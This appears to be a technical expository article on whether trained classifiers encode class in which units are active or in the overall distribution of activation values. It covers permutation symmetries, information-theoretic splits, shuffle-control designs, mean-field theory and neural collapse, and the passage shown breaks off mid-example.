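# Whether Trained Networks Encode Class in Which Units Are Active or in the Overall Distribution of Activation Values

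## Units, activation patterns and class means

A neural network classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes, like cat, truck or ship. It computes a long list of numbers at each stage, and any information about the class has to pass through these lists. Certain positions in a list might take high values for cats and others for trucks. Or the positions might matter little, because the values alone, in any order, differ enough between cats and trucks to identify the class.

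### From an input to a class

Each layer of a network computes a new list of numbers from the list that the previous layer produced. A unit is one position in the new list. *Math for AI safety* (2026) likewise defines a neuron as one coordinate of a layer. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a neuron computed from every number in the previous list. In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks, a unit is a channel, meaning one small filter that slides over the whole image. A later step often averages the filter's responses into a single number.

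A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. (Training adjusts the weights and biases.) It then passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a unit with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and bias −1. The input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the unit is active with value 4. The input (1, 3) gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so its value is zero and it is inactive.

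A layer's activation vector lists the values of all its units on one input. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) arrange the vectors for many inputs as the columns of a table, so each row holds one unit's values across all the inputs. An input's on-off pattern records only whether each unit's value is above zero.

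Hidden layers are the ones between the input and the output. The last hidden layer feeds the readout, which turns its activation vector into one score per class. For each class the readout has a weight for every unit and a bias. With h₁ to hₙ for the values of the n units, the score of class c is

s_c = w_c1 h₁ + w_c2 h₂ + … + w_cn hₙ + b_c

and the class with the largest score is the network's answer. No activation function stands between the last hidden layer and these scores, so the layer has to present the class in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

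Researchers often summarise a class by its class mean, the average activation vector over all inputs of that class, with one entry per unit. The mean is a better summary when the vectors vary less within the class. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured this variation in three families of image networks on seven datasets. When training continued after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images, the last-layer vectors of each class moved closer to their class mean. The mean therefore represents the last-layer vectors of training images well late in training, but it may hide considerable variation in earlier layers or on new images.

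The value distribution of an activation vector is the histogram of its values, ignoring which unit holds each one. Sorting the vector from high to low gives the same information. The vectors (5, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5, 2) have the same value distribution, since both contain one 5, one 2 and two zeros.

### Two hypotheses about where the class lies

Under the identity hypothesis, a network encodes class in which units are active. Images of cats activate one set of units and images of trucks activate another, so losing track of which unit produced each value would remove the class information. Under the distribution hypothesis, the network encodes class only in the overall distribution of activation values, regardless of which unit produced each value.

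The identity hypothesis holds in its purest form in a made-up layer of four units where every cat photograph gives the activation vector (5, 2, 0, 0) and every truck photograph gives (0, 0, 5, 2). The readout adds the first two units for the cat score and the last two for the truck score, so a cat photograph scores 7 for cat and 0 for truck. Both classes have the same activation values in different units, so someone who had only the sorted vectors would see (5, 2, 0, 0) every time and could identify the class no better than chance.

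Suppose the four units have to separate night photographs from day photographs. Every night photograph gives the values 2, 1, 1 and 0, and every day photograph gives 6, 3, 3 and 0, with all orders equally common in both classes. The readout can compute the score for day by adding the four values and subtracting 8, and hold the score for night at zero. A night photograph then scores 4 − 8 = −4 for day and a day photograph scores 12 − 8 = 4, so the network classifies every photograph correctly. The on-off pattern can't separate the classes, because exactly one unit is off for every photograph, and it is equally often any of the four. Shuffling the values before the readout would cause no errors, because their sum would stay the same.

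In the day and night case, the mean over all night photographs is (1, 1, 1, 1), although no night photograph has that vector. A class mean can therefore have a distribution of values that no input in the class has, so an experiment on class means may give different results from the same experiment on individual inputs.

Real layers need not match either invented case. Trucks might activate different units from cats and also activate them more strongly. The class would then be readable both ways, and one would have to measure how much class information remains once the units' identities are removed. In at least one measured case, a total carries most of the information. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) reports on deep spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses instead of graded values. The task was to predict whether a given neuron would fire from the activity of a group of neurons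 functionally linked to it. A classifier that received the record of each neuron in the group did only slightly better than one that received the number firing together. This result does not directly test the distribution hypothesis, because the classifiers predicted a neuron's firing rather than a class, and the neurons' identities had already been used to choose the group.

### Why a unit's number does not matter

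"Which unit" sounds like a matter of position: unit 1, unit 2, unit 3. But the numbering is arbitrary. Consider a network with one hidden layer, where unit j has incoming weights w_j, bias b_j and outgoing weights a_j. Leaving aside the readout's own biases, its output on an input x is

f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x + bₙ).

A compensated permutation reorders a layer's units, along with their incoming weights and biases, and reorders the next layer's weights to match. This leaves the network's function unchanged because each unit contributes one term to a sum, and the order of the terms does not affect the sum. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) trace this observation to Robert Hecht-Nielsen in 1990.

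The cat and truck layer shows why the compensation is necessary. After units 1 and 3 are swapped, a cat photograph gives (0, 2, 5, 0). If the readout's weights are swapped too, the cat score is the sum of units 2 and 3, which is 7 as before. If the readout is unchanged, the cat score is 0 + 2 = 2 and the truck score is 5 + 0 = 5, so the network classifies the cat as a truck.

Kumar and Najan (2026), in *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?*, tested both versions on 60 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With compensation, the class scores matched the originals to within 4 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is rounding error. When they reordered the readout's weights but left the hidden layer alone, accuracy changed by at least half a percentage point in 49 of the 60 networks. In eight networks, no predictions changed, which can happen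 when the reordering swaps silent or duplicate units. A single reordering that changes no predictions is therefore weak evidence that unit identity does not matter.

A layer of n units has n! possible orders, which is 3,628,800 for ten units and a number with more than a thousand digits for 512. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) gives the product of these numbers over all hidden layers as a lower bound on the number of equivalent relabellings of a fully connected network. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) names linear residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, as one feature that breaks this reordering symmetry, because a unit then has further connections that would have to move with it.

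A unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it is relabelled, so unit identity here means a unit's place in the network as defined by those weights. This matters in practice for digital watermarks, which are hidden signatures that owners embed in a network's weights. Several watermarking schemes look for the signature at fixed positions, so a thief can defeat them with a compensated permutation and keep a network that works as well as before. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) reversed the permutation by comparing each unit's incoming weights with those of the original units. In an image network for CIFAR-10, this put every unit of the layer back in its place, even after some further training had altered the weights. They also showed that weights can distinguish units when responses do not, since they found two units whose outputs matched on the same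 input but whose incoming weights were almost unrelated, with a similarity of −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Rescaling a network's units, like reordering them, can leave its function unchanged. Because ReLU turns twice the input into twice the output, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles that unit's values without changing the network's output. This is a problem for the distribution hypothesis. If unit 1 of the cat and truck layer is rescaled this way, cats give (10, 2, 0, 0) while trucks still give (0, 0, 5, 2). The sorted vectors now differ, so the values alone, without unit identities, separate the classes perfectly, even though the on-off patterns and the network's function are the same as before. Value distributions may therefore differ between classes because the classes use different units that happen to run at different scales. Theiss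 and colleagues show that choosing the version of a network with the smallest norm can, under certain conditions, determine these scales, but a trained network need not be that version.

In a ReLU network, which units are active depends mostly on the network itself and not on how we choose to describe it. Without an activation function, one could replace every unit in a hidden layer with a blend of all the units and have the next layer undo the blending. Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook page *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), suspects that something similar holds for ordinary networks. One network might have a unit that represents a particular face while completely equivalent networks have no such unit, so finding the face in a single unit would be luck. For ReLU this is mostly wrong. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and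 colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear maps can pass through common activation functions. For ReLU these are only reorderings combined with positive rescalings, which do not blend units. Networks with more units than they need allow some other changes. As Theiss and colleagues describe, one can split a unit into copies or add units whose contributions cancel.

### Codes spread over many units

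The identity hypothesis does not require each class to have its own units, as it did in the cat and truck layer. The class may be encoded in a combination of units, none of which identifies it alone. Neuroscientists draw a similar contrast with the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds only to one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that the "Jennifer Aniston neuron" also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, and treats a distributed representation, in which a combination of neuron activations represents a concept, as more plausible.

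Suppose a network has six units, which take the value 1 when active and 0 otherwise. A cat photograph activates any two of units 1 to 3 and any one of units 4 to 6, while a truck photograph activates any one of units 1 to 3 and any two of units 4 to 6. Unit 1 is active on two thirds of cats and one third of trucks, so guessing the class from unit 1 alone is right two thirds of the time. A readout that compares the sum of the first three units with the sum of the last three is always right. Every photograph produces three ones and three zeros, so the distribution of values is the same for both classes. Such a spread-out code depends on unit identity just as much as private units do, because the readout must use the correct three units for each class.

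This question matters to anyone who assigns meanings to single units, a practice that has had a revival. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current language models have one main function. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. If a layer encoded class only in the overall distribution of its activation values, a label such as "the truck unit" would describe nothing that the network uses. If it matters which units are active, the label may be right, but the unit may also be just one part of a code that requires the whole group.

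## What a random permutation removes and what it leaves

A random permutation keeps every value in a layer's activation vector but changes which unit holds it. If a network still recognises the class afterwards, this suggests that the distribution of values encodes the class, while failure suggests that the encoding depends on which units are active. Neither result is conclusive, because the outcome also depends on which inputs share a permutation and whether the experimenter keeps the trained readout or fits a new one.

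### Splitting the class information in two

An activation vector consists of a sorted list of values and an assignment, which records the unit that holds each value. In the cat and truck layer, the two classes differ only in the assignment. *Benefiting from Disorder* (Varshney and Goyal, 2007) makes the same split to study data compression. One of its examples is an anagram, which is useless for reading the text but may be enough to identify the language, because the letter frequencies are intact.

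Information theory can put a number on each part. The mutual information I(class; X) is the amount, in bits, by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about the class. With two equally common classes it is at most 1 bit. Learning the sorted values reduces the uncertainty by some amount, and then learning the assignment may reduce it further. Together the two determine the activation vector, so the reductions add up to what the whole vector provides:

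I(class; activations) = I(class; sorted values) + I(class; assignment to units given sorted values)

This is the chain rule for mutual information. The terms are 0 bits and 1 bit in the cat and truck layer, and 1 bit and 0 bits in the night and day layer, where all orders were equally common. A real layer can fall anywhere in between, so the question becomes how much of the class information each hypothesis accounts for. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, use a similar split to ask whether a network's earlier layers hold evidence that its last layer lacks. They stress that such an equation is an identity. It shows where extra evidence would have to be, but only an experiment can show whether any exists.

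The way activation values are assigned to units can hold more than enough information to identify the class. The d! possible orders of d units can encode up to log₂(d!) bits, which is about 22 bits for ten units and about 3,875 for 512. Identifying one of ten classes takes about 3.3 bits. Varshney and Goyal point out that ties reduce this capacity, and ReLU layers have many ties among their inactive units. For example, the vector (5, 2, 0, 0) has 12 distinct arrangements rather than 24, because swapping the zeros changes nothing.

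The two terms need some care, because the sorted values come first and get the credit for anything that both parts reveal. In the rescaled cat and truck layer, with (10, 2, 0, 0) for cats and (0, 0, 5, 2) for trucks, the second term is zero, yet the assignment alone would identify the class just as well. One can also apply the chain rule in the other order, as *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) does for a different pair of quantities:

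I(class; activations) = I(class; assignment) + I(class; sorted values given assignment)

A small second term in the original equation therefore means that the assignment adds little class information to the sorted values, though the assignment may still be informative on its own. The second term can also be large when the assignment alone gives no information about the class. Suppose cats produce (1, 0) or (0, 2) and trucks produce (0, 1) or (2, 0), all equally often. Neither the sorted values nor which unit is more active gives any information about the class on its own, but together they always determine it, so the second term is 1 bit.

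Researchers can't estimate the second term directly in a wide layer, because no dataset contains more than a tiny fraction of the possible assignments. Instead, they permute the units and measure how class scores, distances or accuracy change.

### What a fixed readout receives

Suppose an experimenter takes the mean activation vector m of one class, permutes it at random over the d units of the last hidden layer, and leaves the readout as trained. Let w be the readout's weights for one of the classes. Leaving aside the bias, which a permutation does not affect, the new score is

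s = w₁ m_π(1) + w₂ m_π(2) + … + w_d m_π(d)

where π(i) is the position from which unit i received its new value. Every entry of m is equally likely to land on unit i, so that unit holds mean(m) on average and contributes w_i × mean(m). Adding up the units gives the expected score:

E[s] = d × mean(w) × mean(m)

For the variance, let SS(m) be the centred sum of squares, which is the sum of (m_i − mean(m))² over all units, and define SS(w) in the same way. The value on any one unit has variance SS(m)/d. Values on two different units are not independent, because an entry that has gone to one unit cannot also go to another, and this gives them a correlation of −1/(d−1). The variance of the score is therefore

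Var(s) = (SS(m)/d) × [sum of w_i² − (sum of w_i w_j over all pairs i ≠ j)/(d−1)]

The square bracket simplifies to d × SS(w)/(d−1), which leaves

Var(s) = SS(w) × SS(m) / (d−1)

Han (2024), in *An Introduction to Permutation Processes (version 0.5)*, proves a more general version and credits it to Wassily Hoeffding in 1951.

Suppose two classes have means m_A = (4, 2, 0, 0) and m_B = (0, 0, 2, 4), and the readout's weights for each class equal that class's mean. Before permutation, the score for m_A is 4×4 + 2×2 = 20 for class A and 0 for class B. The entries of m_A and of both sets of weights average 1.5, so after a random permutation the expected score is 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 for either class. The squared deviations from that average sum to 11 for m_A and for each set of weights, so the permuted score has variance 11 × 11 / 3 = 40.3 and standard deviation about 6.35.

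Individual permutations vary widely around the average. Of the 12 distinct arrangements of m_A, five still give class A the higher score, five give class B the higher score, and two produce a tie. The readout is at chance on average, but a single permutation could easily leave its answer correct, so the experimenter has to repeat the permutation many times.

On average, the permuted score depends on m only through mean(m), so a fixed readout can rely only on the layer's total activation. That total is enough in the night and day layer, where the weights are all 1, so SS(w) and the variance are zero. But if one class gives (4, 0, 0, 0) in any order and another gives (1, 1, 1, 1), both total 4, so their expected scores are the same even though the sorted values separate them perfectly. A readout made of weighted sums can therefore fail after a permutation even when the values still determine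 the class.

The same formulas apply at an earlier layer, with w as the incoming weights of one unit in the next layer and s as its sum before the activation function. The unit's average output after ReLU depends on both the mean and the spread of s, so later layers may be able to use differences in the value distribution that a weighted sum cannot. Permuting the activations gives the same scores as applying the inverse permutation to the weights instead, so the formulas also cover experiments that rearrange connections.

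The original score lies r × √(d−1) standard deviations above the average permuted score, where r is the correlation across units between the weights and the class mean. In the example, r is 1, and the original score of 20 is 1.73 standard deviations above the permuted average of 9. In a layer of 512 units, a correlation of only 0.2 would put the original score 4.5 standard deviations above the average. Han also gives conditions under which permuted scores in a wide layer approximately follow a bell curve. For sums of weights times values, *The asymptotic normality of (s,s+1)-cores with distinct parts* (2018) traces the classical result to Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz in 1944. On that curve, a score 4.5 standard deviations above the average would be very rare. Even a weak correlation can therefore produce a statistically significant difference in a wide layer, but the significance shows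 only that the weights and the units are aligned to some degree. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to how much the alignment matters.

### How far apart the permuted means lie

Some experiments dispense with the readout and measure how far apart the class means are. The squared distance between two means is

‖m_A − m_B‖² = ‖m_A‖² + ‖m_B‖² − 2 m_A·m_B

where ‖m‖² is the sum of the squared entries and m_A·m_B is the sum of the products of matching entries. If each mean receives its own random permutation, the squared lengths stay the same. Only the last term changes, and by the argument used for the score its expected value is 2d × mean(m_A) × mean(m_B). The expected squared distance is therefore

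‖m_A‖² + ‖m_B‖² − 2d × mean(m_A) × mean(m_B)

In the example, the squared distance between the two means is 20 + 20 − 0 = 40 before permutation and averages 20 + 20 − 18 = 22 afterwards. Individual draws range from 0, when the permuted means are identical, to 40, when they again share no active unit.

Permutation can also push classes apart. If m_B is instead (4, 0, 2, 0), it shares its most active unit with m_A, and the squared distance rises from 8 before permutation to an average of 22 afterwards. The average is still 22 because the sorted values are the same as before. If the two means were identical, the squared distance would rise from 0 to 22. On average, permutation reduces the distance when the two means are negatively correlated across units and increases it when they are positively correlated. A layer in which some units respond strongly to every class would tend to have positively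 correlated means, so permuting it would push the classes apart.

This happens only when the classes receive different permutations. A single permutation shared by all inputs leaves every distance unchanged, because it is a special case of a rotation or reflection of the whole space. Baghayi-Nejad, Kim and Ye (2026) note in *TWIST*, a paper on image generators, that no measure based only on pairwise similarities can detect such a transformation.

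### Why a refitted readout can be misleading

After changing a layer, researchers often fit a new readout to find out what class information remains. If they choose a separate permutation for each class, the new readout can pick up class information that the original activations did not contain.

Suppose every input of class A and every input of class B gives the vector (4, 2, 0, 0). The layer has no information about the class, so no readout can do better than chance. The experimenter then draws one permutation for each class. Class A happens to stay at (4, 2, 0, 0), while class B moves to (0, 0, 2, 4). A new readout with weights equal to these two vectors gives the correct class a score of 20 and the other class a score of 0, so it is right every time. Processing data cannot normally add information about the class, but it did here because the experimenter used the class label to decide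 which permutation to apply.

Two independent permutations of this vector give different results 11 times out of 12, so the example does not depend on an unusual choice of permutations. In a layer of 512 units, the results practically always differ, and the correlation between two permuted means is typically within about 0.04 of zero, so the classes are easy to tell apart. Testing on new inputs does not reveal the problem, because the experimenter uses their true labels to apply the same class permutations to them.

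Work on "unlearnable" datasets deliberately exploits the same effect. To stop others from training on a collection of images, someone adds a small class-specific pattern to each image. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) designs these patterns so that a network learns a simple link between pattern and label instead of the image's content. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) describes a check for this. The experimenter adds the correct class's pattern, a wrong class's pattern, or a random one to test images. A network that has learned only the patterns should score 100%, 0% and chance respectively. The check also works for permutations. If applying class B's permutation to new class A vectors makes the refitted readout output B, the readout has learned the permutation.

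In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded neurons in monkeys under eight task conditions. For one control, they moved the average activity of each condition to a random location and shuffled the neuron labels differently for each condition. They note that a refitted decoder can typically still recover the task variables from such random arrangements. They therefore used this control for a stricter measure, in which the decoder trains on some conditions and has to generalise to others. What it learns about the permutations of the training conditions does not help with the rest. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) likewise permute a model's hidden dimensions separately in each condition for measures that compare conditions, but they shuffle the class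 labels for ordinary decoding accuracy.

Subtracting a pattern can cause the same problem as permuting. Lässig (2026), in *Reading a neuron's tuning from its correlations with other neurons*, wanted to remove one class-level pattern from a table of correlations between neurons in mouse visual cortex, where the classes were the neurons' preferred orientations. Subtracting the pattern would have required the true classes and put them into the data, so Lässig used a simulated population of neurons instead.

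The simplest way to avoid the leak is to keep the readout fixed, since the trained weights contain no information about permutations drawn later. An experimenter who needs a new readout can fit it with one set of class permutations and test it with another, which returns accuracy on identical classes to chance on average. The experimenter can also split the inputs of a single class into two arbitrary groups and give each group its own permutation. If a refitted readout separates these groups as well as it separates real classes, its accuracy on the real classes is not evidence about the network.

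### Five designs compared

The table lists five ways to shuffle a layer. "Chance" is correct if the classes have about the same total activation, and the last column is correct if, within each class, all orders of the values are equally common, as in the night and day layer.

| Design | What it preserves | What it destroys | Result if unit identity carries the class | Result if only the values carry the class |
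|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensated permutation | Everything the network computes | Only the numbering of the units | No change | No change |
| Uncompensated permutation, the same for all inputs | All class information and all distances between inputs | The match between units and the next layer's weights | Fixed readout falls to chance; refitted readout recovers | No change |
| Class-wise permutation | Each input's sorted values; distances within a class | The overlap between classes | Fixed readout falls to chance; refitted readout succeeds | Fixed readout does not change; refitted readout succeeds |
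| Fresh permutation for each input | Each input's sorted values | All information in the assignment | Fixed and refitted readouts fall to chance | Fixed readout does not change; refitted readout can succeed |
| One unit's values shuffled across inputs | That unit's overall distribution; all other units | That unit's link to the class and to other units | Large or small loss | Large or small loss |

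A compensated permutation supports neither hypothesis, but it is a useful check on the code. If the scores change by more than rounding error, the experimenter has made a mistake.

An uncompensated permutation tests whether a readout depends on unit identity only if the readout stays fixed, because a refitted readout can learn the new positions. *An application of neighbourhoods in digraphs to the classification of binary dynamics* (2021) applied the same uncompensated permutation to the neurons of a simulated brain circuit for every stimulus. The permutation is reversible, so the responses to the eight kinds of stimulus remained as distinct as before. If a fixed readout falls to chance after the permutation, it depends on unit identity. That would rule out the pure form of the distribution hypothesis, in which all orders of the activation values are equally common. Under that hypothesis,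 the permuted vectors would have the same statistics as the originals, so every fixed readout would keep its accuracy.

However, a fall in accuracy does not show that the values lack class information. Suppose every night photograph gives (2, 1, 1, 0), every day photograph gives (6, 3, 3, 0), and the readout classifies a photograph as day when unit 1 is above 4. The sorted values alone determine the class, so knowing which unit has which value adds nothing. Yet three out of four permutations put a 3 or a 0 on unit 1 for day photographs, and the readout misclassifies those photographs as night. A fixed readout tests only the class information the network uses, and the layer may contain more.

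For a fixed readout, class-wise permutation has the same expected effect on each class as a single shared permutation, because either way each class gets one random order. Class-wise permutation is mainly useful for measuring how much the overlap between classes matters. Its disadvantage is that all the inputs of a class move together, so ten classes with one permutation each give only ten random draws, even if the dataset has 50,000 images.

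A fresh permutation for each input comes closest to measuring the first term of the chain rule. The new order is random and independent of the class, and sorting a shuffled vector recovers its sorted values, so the shuffled vectors have exactly as much class information as the sorted values. Varshney and Goyal prove the underlying fact that order and values are independent when all orders are equally likely. The shuffling uses no labels, so refitting a readout is safe. If accuracy falls to chance, that supports the identity hypothesis, and if it stays at its original level, the values are sufficient. An intermediate result suggests that both unit identity and the values contribute, although differences in scale between units can also raise accuracy here, as in the rescaled cat and truck layer.

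The refitted readout must also be able to find whatever class information the permutation leaves. *Diffeomorphic Learning* (2018) includes a made-up task with 100 coordinates, in which one class has ten active in a row and the other has eleven. The starting position varies, and the active values range from 0.75 to 1.25. The best linear rule is to add up all the coordinates, which would be wrong about 14% of the time with a threshold of 10.5. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier that has to learn a weight for each coordinate, was wrong 39% of the time even with 500 training examples per class. A classifier that receives each vector's values in sorted order does not have to learn that order is irrelevant, so it gives a fairer test than one that receives them shuffled.

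Drawing a fresh permutation for each item is a weak control when the aim is to show a particular structure. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) found that the choice of control was among its most consequential decisions. It permuted each gene's features separately and ranked this as the weakest of its five controls. A result that beats this control shows only that something besides the collection of values matters.

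Shuffling one unit's values across inputs measures how much the readout depends on that unit when the others are intact. It does not test whether it matters which unit holds which value, as the two invented layers show. In the cat and truck layer, only unit identity distinguishes the classes, yet shuffling any one of the four units causes no errors. When unit 1 is shuffled, about half the cats receive a zero there but still score 2 for cat and 0 for truck, and about half the trucks receive a 5 but still score 7 for truck and 5 for cat. In the night and day layer, unit identity is irrelevant, yet shuffling any one unit makes the readout wrong on about 11% of photographs and leaves another 3% tied.

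One can extend this design to all units by shuffling each one separately. *Noise-Robust Modes of the Retinal Population Code have the Geometry of "Ridges"* (2016) did this with retinal recordings by shuffling each neuron's activity over time. Every neuron kept its average firing rate, but all correlations between neurons disappeared. In a classifier, shuffling each unit's values across all inputs removes class information under either hypothesis, so it provides only a baseline.

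Restricting the shuffle to inputs of the same class is more informative, because each unit keeps its average for the class and only the coordination between units is lost. In the six-unit code described earlier, the readout was always right. After a within-class shuffle, it is right on 68% of cats, wrong on 10% and tied on 22%. A class-wise permutation can separate classes that were identical to begin with. The within-class shuffle also uses the labels, but it cannot do this if the classes are large, because every value stays on its own unit.

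The number of permutations limits how small a p-value any of these tests can give. *CANNs* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for studying neural activity, notes that the smallest possible p-value with S permutations is 1/(S+1). Fifty permutations can never give a p-value below about 0.02, however large the effect, while 999 can reach 0.001.

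## Theory of how trained units come to stand for classes

Before training, the weights of all units in a layer are random draws from the same distribution, so no unit is more likely than another to end up responding to cats. Theorists have studied simplified networks to find out when training gives units different class roles and what those roles are.

### A wide layer as a distribution over units

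Mean-field theory, an approach borrowed from physics, describes a very wide layer by a distribution over its units instead of listing them one by one. This may sound like support for the distribution hypothesis, but it is a different distribution. Take a network with one hidden layer of n units, where unit j has incoming weights w_j and outgoing weight a_j, and let the output be an average over units:

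f(x) = (1/n) × [a₁ ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₙ ReLU(wₙ·x)]

As n grows, the average approaches an expected value over a distribution of pairs (a, w):

f(x) = E[a × ReLU(w·x)]

Ren, Zhou and Ge (2023) use this form in *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* and note that permuting the neurons leaves it unchanged. This is because each unit keeps its incoming and outgoing weights when it moves, as in a compensated permutation. A histogram of activations records the values ReLU(w·x) but not the outgoing weight paired with each.

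Suppose half the units have outgoing weight 1 and give the value 2 for cats and 0 for trucks, while the other half have outgoing weight −1 and give 0 for cats and 2 for trucks. The output is 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, but both classes have the same histogram, half twos and half zeros. By the earlier formulas for a fixed readout, shuffling the activations while leaving the outgoing weights in place gives an average output of zero for both classes, with a standard deviation of only about 0.045 for 500 units. The mean-field description therefore includes the pairing of activations with outgoing weights, which is unnecessary under the distribution hypothesis.

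A mean-field description of a network with several hidden layers has to track more, because each unit has many outgoing weights. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) preserves the pairing between a unit's incoming and outgoing weights by making the distribution of the outgoing weights depend on the incoming ones. *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks* (Nguyen and Pham, 2020) gives every unit a permanent label and treats each weight as a function of the labels of the two units it connects.

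Nguyen and Pham also found a case in which units can't acquire separate roles. If a network has at least four layers, independent random starting weights and constant starting biases, then in the infinite-width limit all the weights of an intermediate layer change by the same amount during training, so every unit in that layer learns the same thing. The result depends on averaging over units at every layer, as in the formula above. Nguyen and Pham avoid the problem by starting from correlated weights.

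### How starting weights can decide a unit's class

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* notes that when nothing in a layer's design distinguishes its units, the starting weights determine which unit learns which feature. Min, Zhu and Vidal (2025) analyzed this process mathematically in *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks*, for a network with one hidden ReLU layer and very small starting weights. They assumed that any two inputs of the same class are positively correlated and any two of different classes are negatively correlated.

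With two classes, each unit has a single outgoing weight, whose sign never changes during training. While all weights are tiny, the units barely affect one another. If a unit's outgoing weight is positive, its incoming weights turn towards the average input of the positive class, unless the unit becomes inactive on every training input. If the outgoing weight is negative, the incoming weights turn towards the other class in the same way. Eventually each unit that has not become inactive responds to all the training inputs of one class and none of the other, and the two groups of units train separately from then on. By the end of training, all inputs of a class produce the same pattern of activation across units, and only the pattern's overall strength varies.

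This is the cat and truck layer again, where a random initial sign decides which class each unit represents. But the assumptions are strong. For instance, two photographs can be negatively correlated in this sense only after preprocessing, because raw pixel values are never negative. Min and colleagues report that simple real data come close to meeting the condition. For more than two classes, their proof also requires every unit to start with a clear leaning towards one class, which random starting weights don't guarantee.

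### Coding schemes and frozen roles

Several classes can also share a unit. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) define a unit's code as the set of classes that activate it, and a coding scheme as all the codes in a layer. They work out what networks that fit the training data typically look like, rather than following one training run, and treat small weights as more probable than large ones. Sampling such networks resembles training for a long time with added noise. The theory applies to fully connected networks when both the width and the number of training examples are very large. In these networks, the output is an average over units, which forces the last hidden layer to learn strong class features.

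The coding scheme depends on the activation function. In linear networks, which have none, every unit responds to every class with varying strength. Sigmoidal units, whose values lie between 0 and 1, form large groups with the same code. In a test with 500 sigmoidal units and three classes, most units responded to two classes and a few to all three. The codes also depended on the target output for the wrong classes. When this was 0.1 instead of 0.5, the layer had six codes, one for each single class and each pair.

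ReLU networks had the sparsest coding scheme. In the same three-class test, three of the 500 units had very large activations, one for each class, and the other 497 carried little class information. Half the training examples belonged to one class and a quarter to each of the other two. The two smaller classes play the same role in the task, and the theory predicts equally strong readout weights for the units that represent them. The sorted activation values for these two classes should therefore look alike, so the classes would have to be distinguished by which unit is active.

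Once a unit in the last layer has a code, the unit may be unable to change it. Swapping the roles of units in a solution gives an equivalent solution, so the theory treats all units alike on average. But a network can move between these solutions only through networks that also fit the data. In the last layer of a sigmoidal network, a unit's readout weights can take only a few separate sets of values, and the values in between are extremely improbable if the network is wide. The unit would have to pass through those values to change its code, so its readout weights stay fixed, and so does its code, because its activations depend on those weights. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking. It does not happen in linear networks, where the readout weights vary continuously and kept changing during sampling.

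In earlier layers, activations do not depend on the readout weights in this way. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky sampled sigmoidal networks with two hidden layers and found that first-layer units switched codes while last-layer units did not. Reordering the first-layer units made the last sample match the first, so the coding scheme had survived even though individual units had changed roles. In ReLU networks, however, first-layer units also kept their roles.

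A unit's identity still matters even if its role changes. The next layer's weights have to fit the units' current codes, so permuting the units without adjusting those weights to match should still disrupt the network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) stresses that freezing does not remove the network's exact permutation symmetry, and cautions against treating symmetry breaking among neurons as universal.

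It is uncertain how far these schemes extend to ordinary image networks. With 100 training images of three handwritten digits, the codes largely carried over to new images. With 100 photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes, sigmoidal networks had clear codes on the training images but not on new ones. Training on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images brought accuracy to only 45%. The theory also requires penalizing large readout weights more strongly as the dataset grows, and van Meegen and Sompolinsky know of no common use of such a penalty. They think this may be why nobody had seen the schemes before.

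### Neural collapse fixes angles but not axes

Neural collapse is a regularity that Papyan and colleagues found in image networks late in training. Activation vectors gather around their class means, as described earlier, and the means form an arrangement called a simplex. After the average of all class means is subtracted from each one, the centred means have equal lengths and equal angles between them, as far apart as possible. For K classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(K−1), so the centred means of ten classes are about 96 degrees apart. The readout's weights for each class also line up with its centred mean, and the network eventually assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

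Lengths and angles say nothing about which units are active, because rotating the whole arrangement leaves them unchanged. Suppose four classes have the means

(2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0), (0, 0, 0, 2)

in one layer and

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1)

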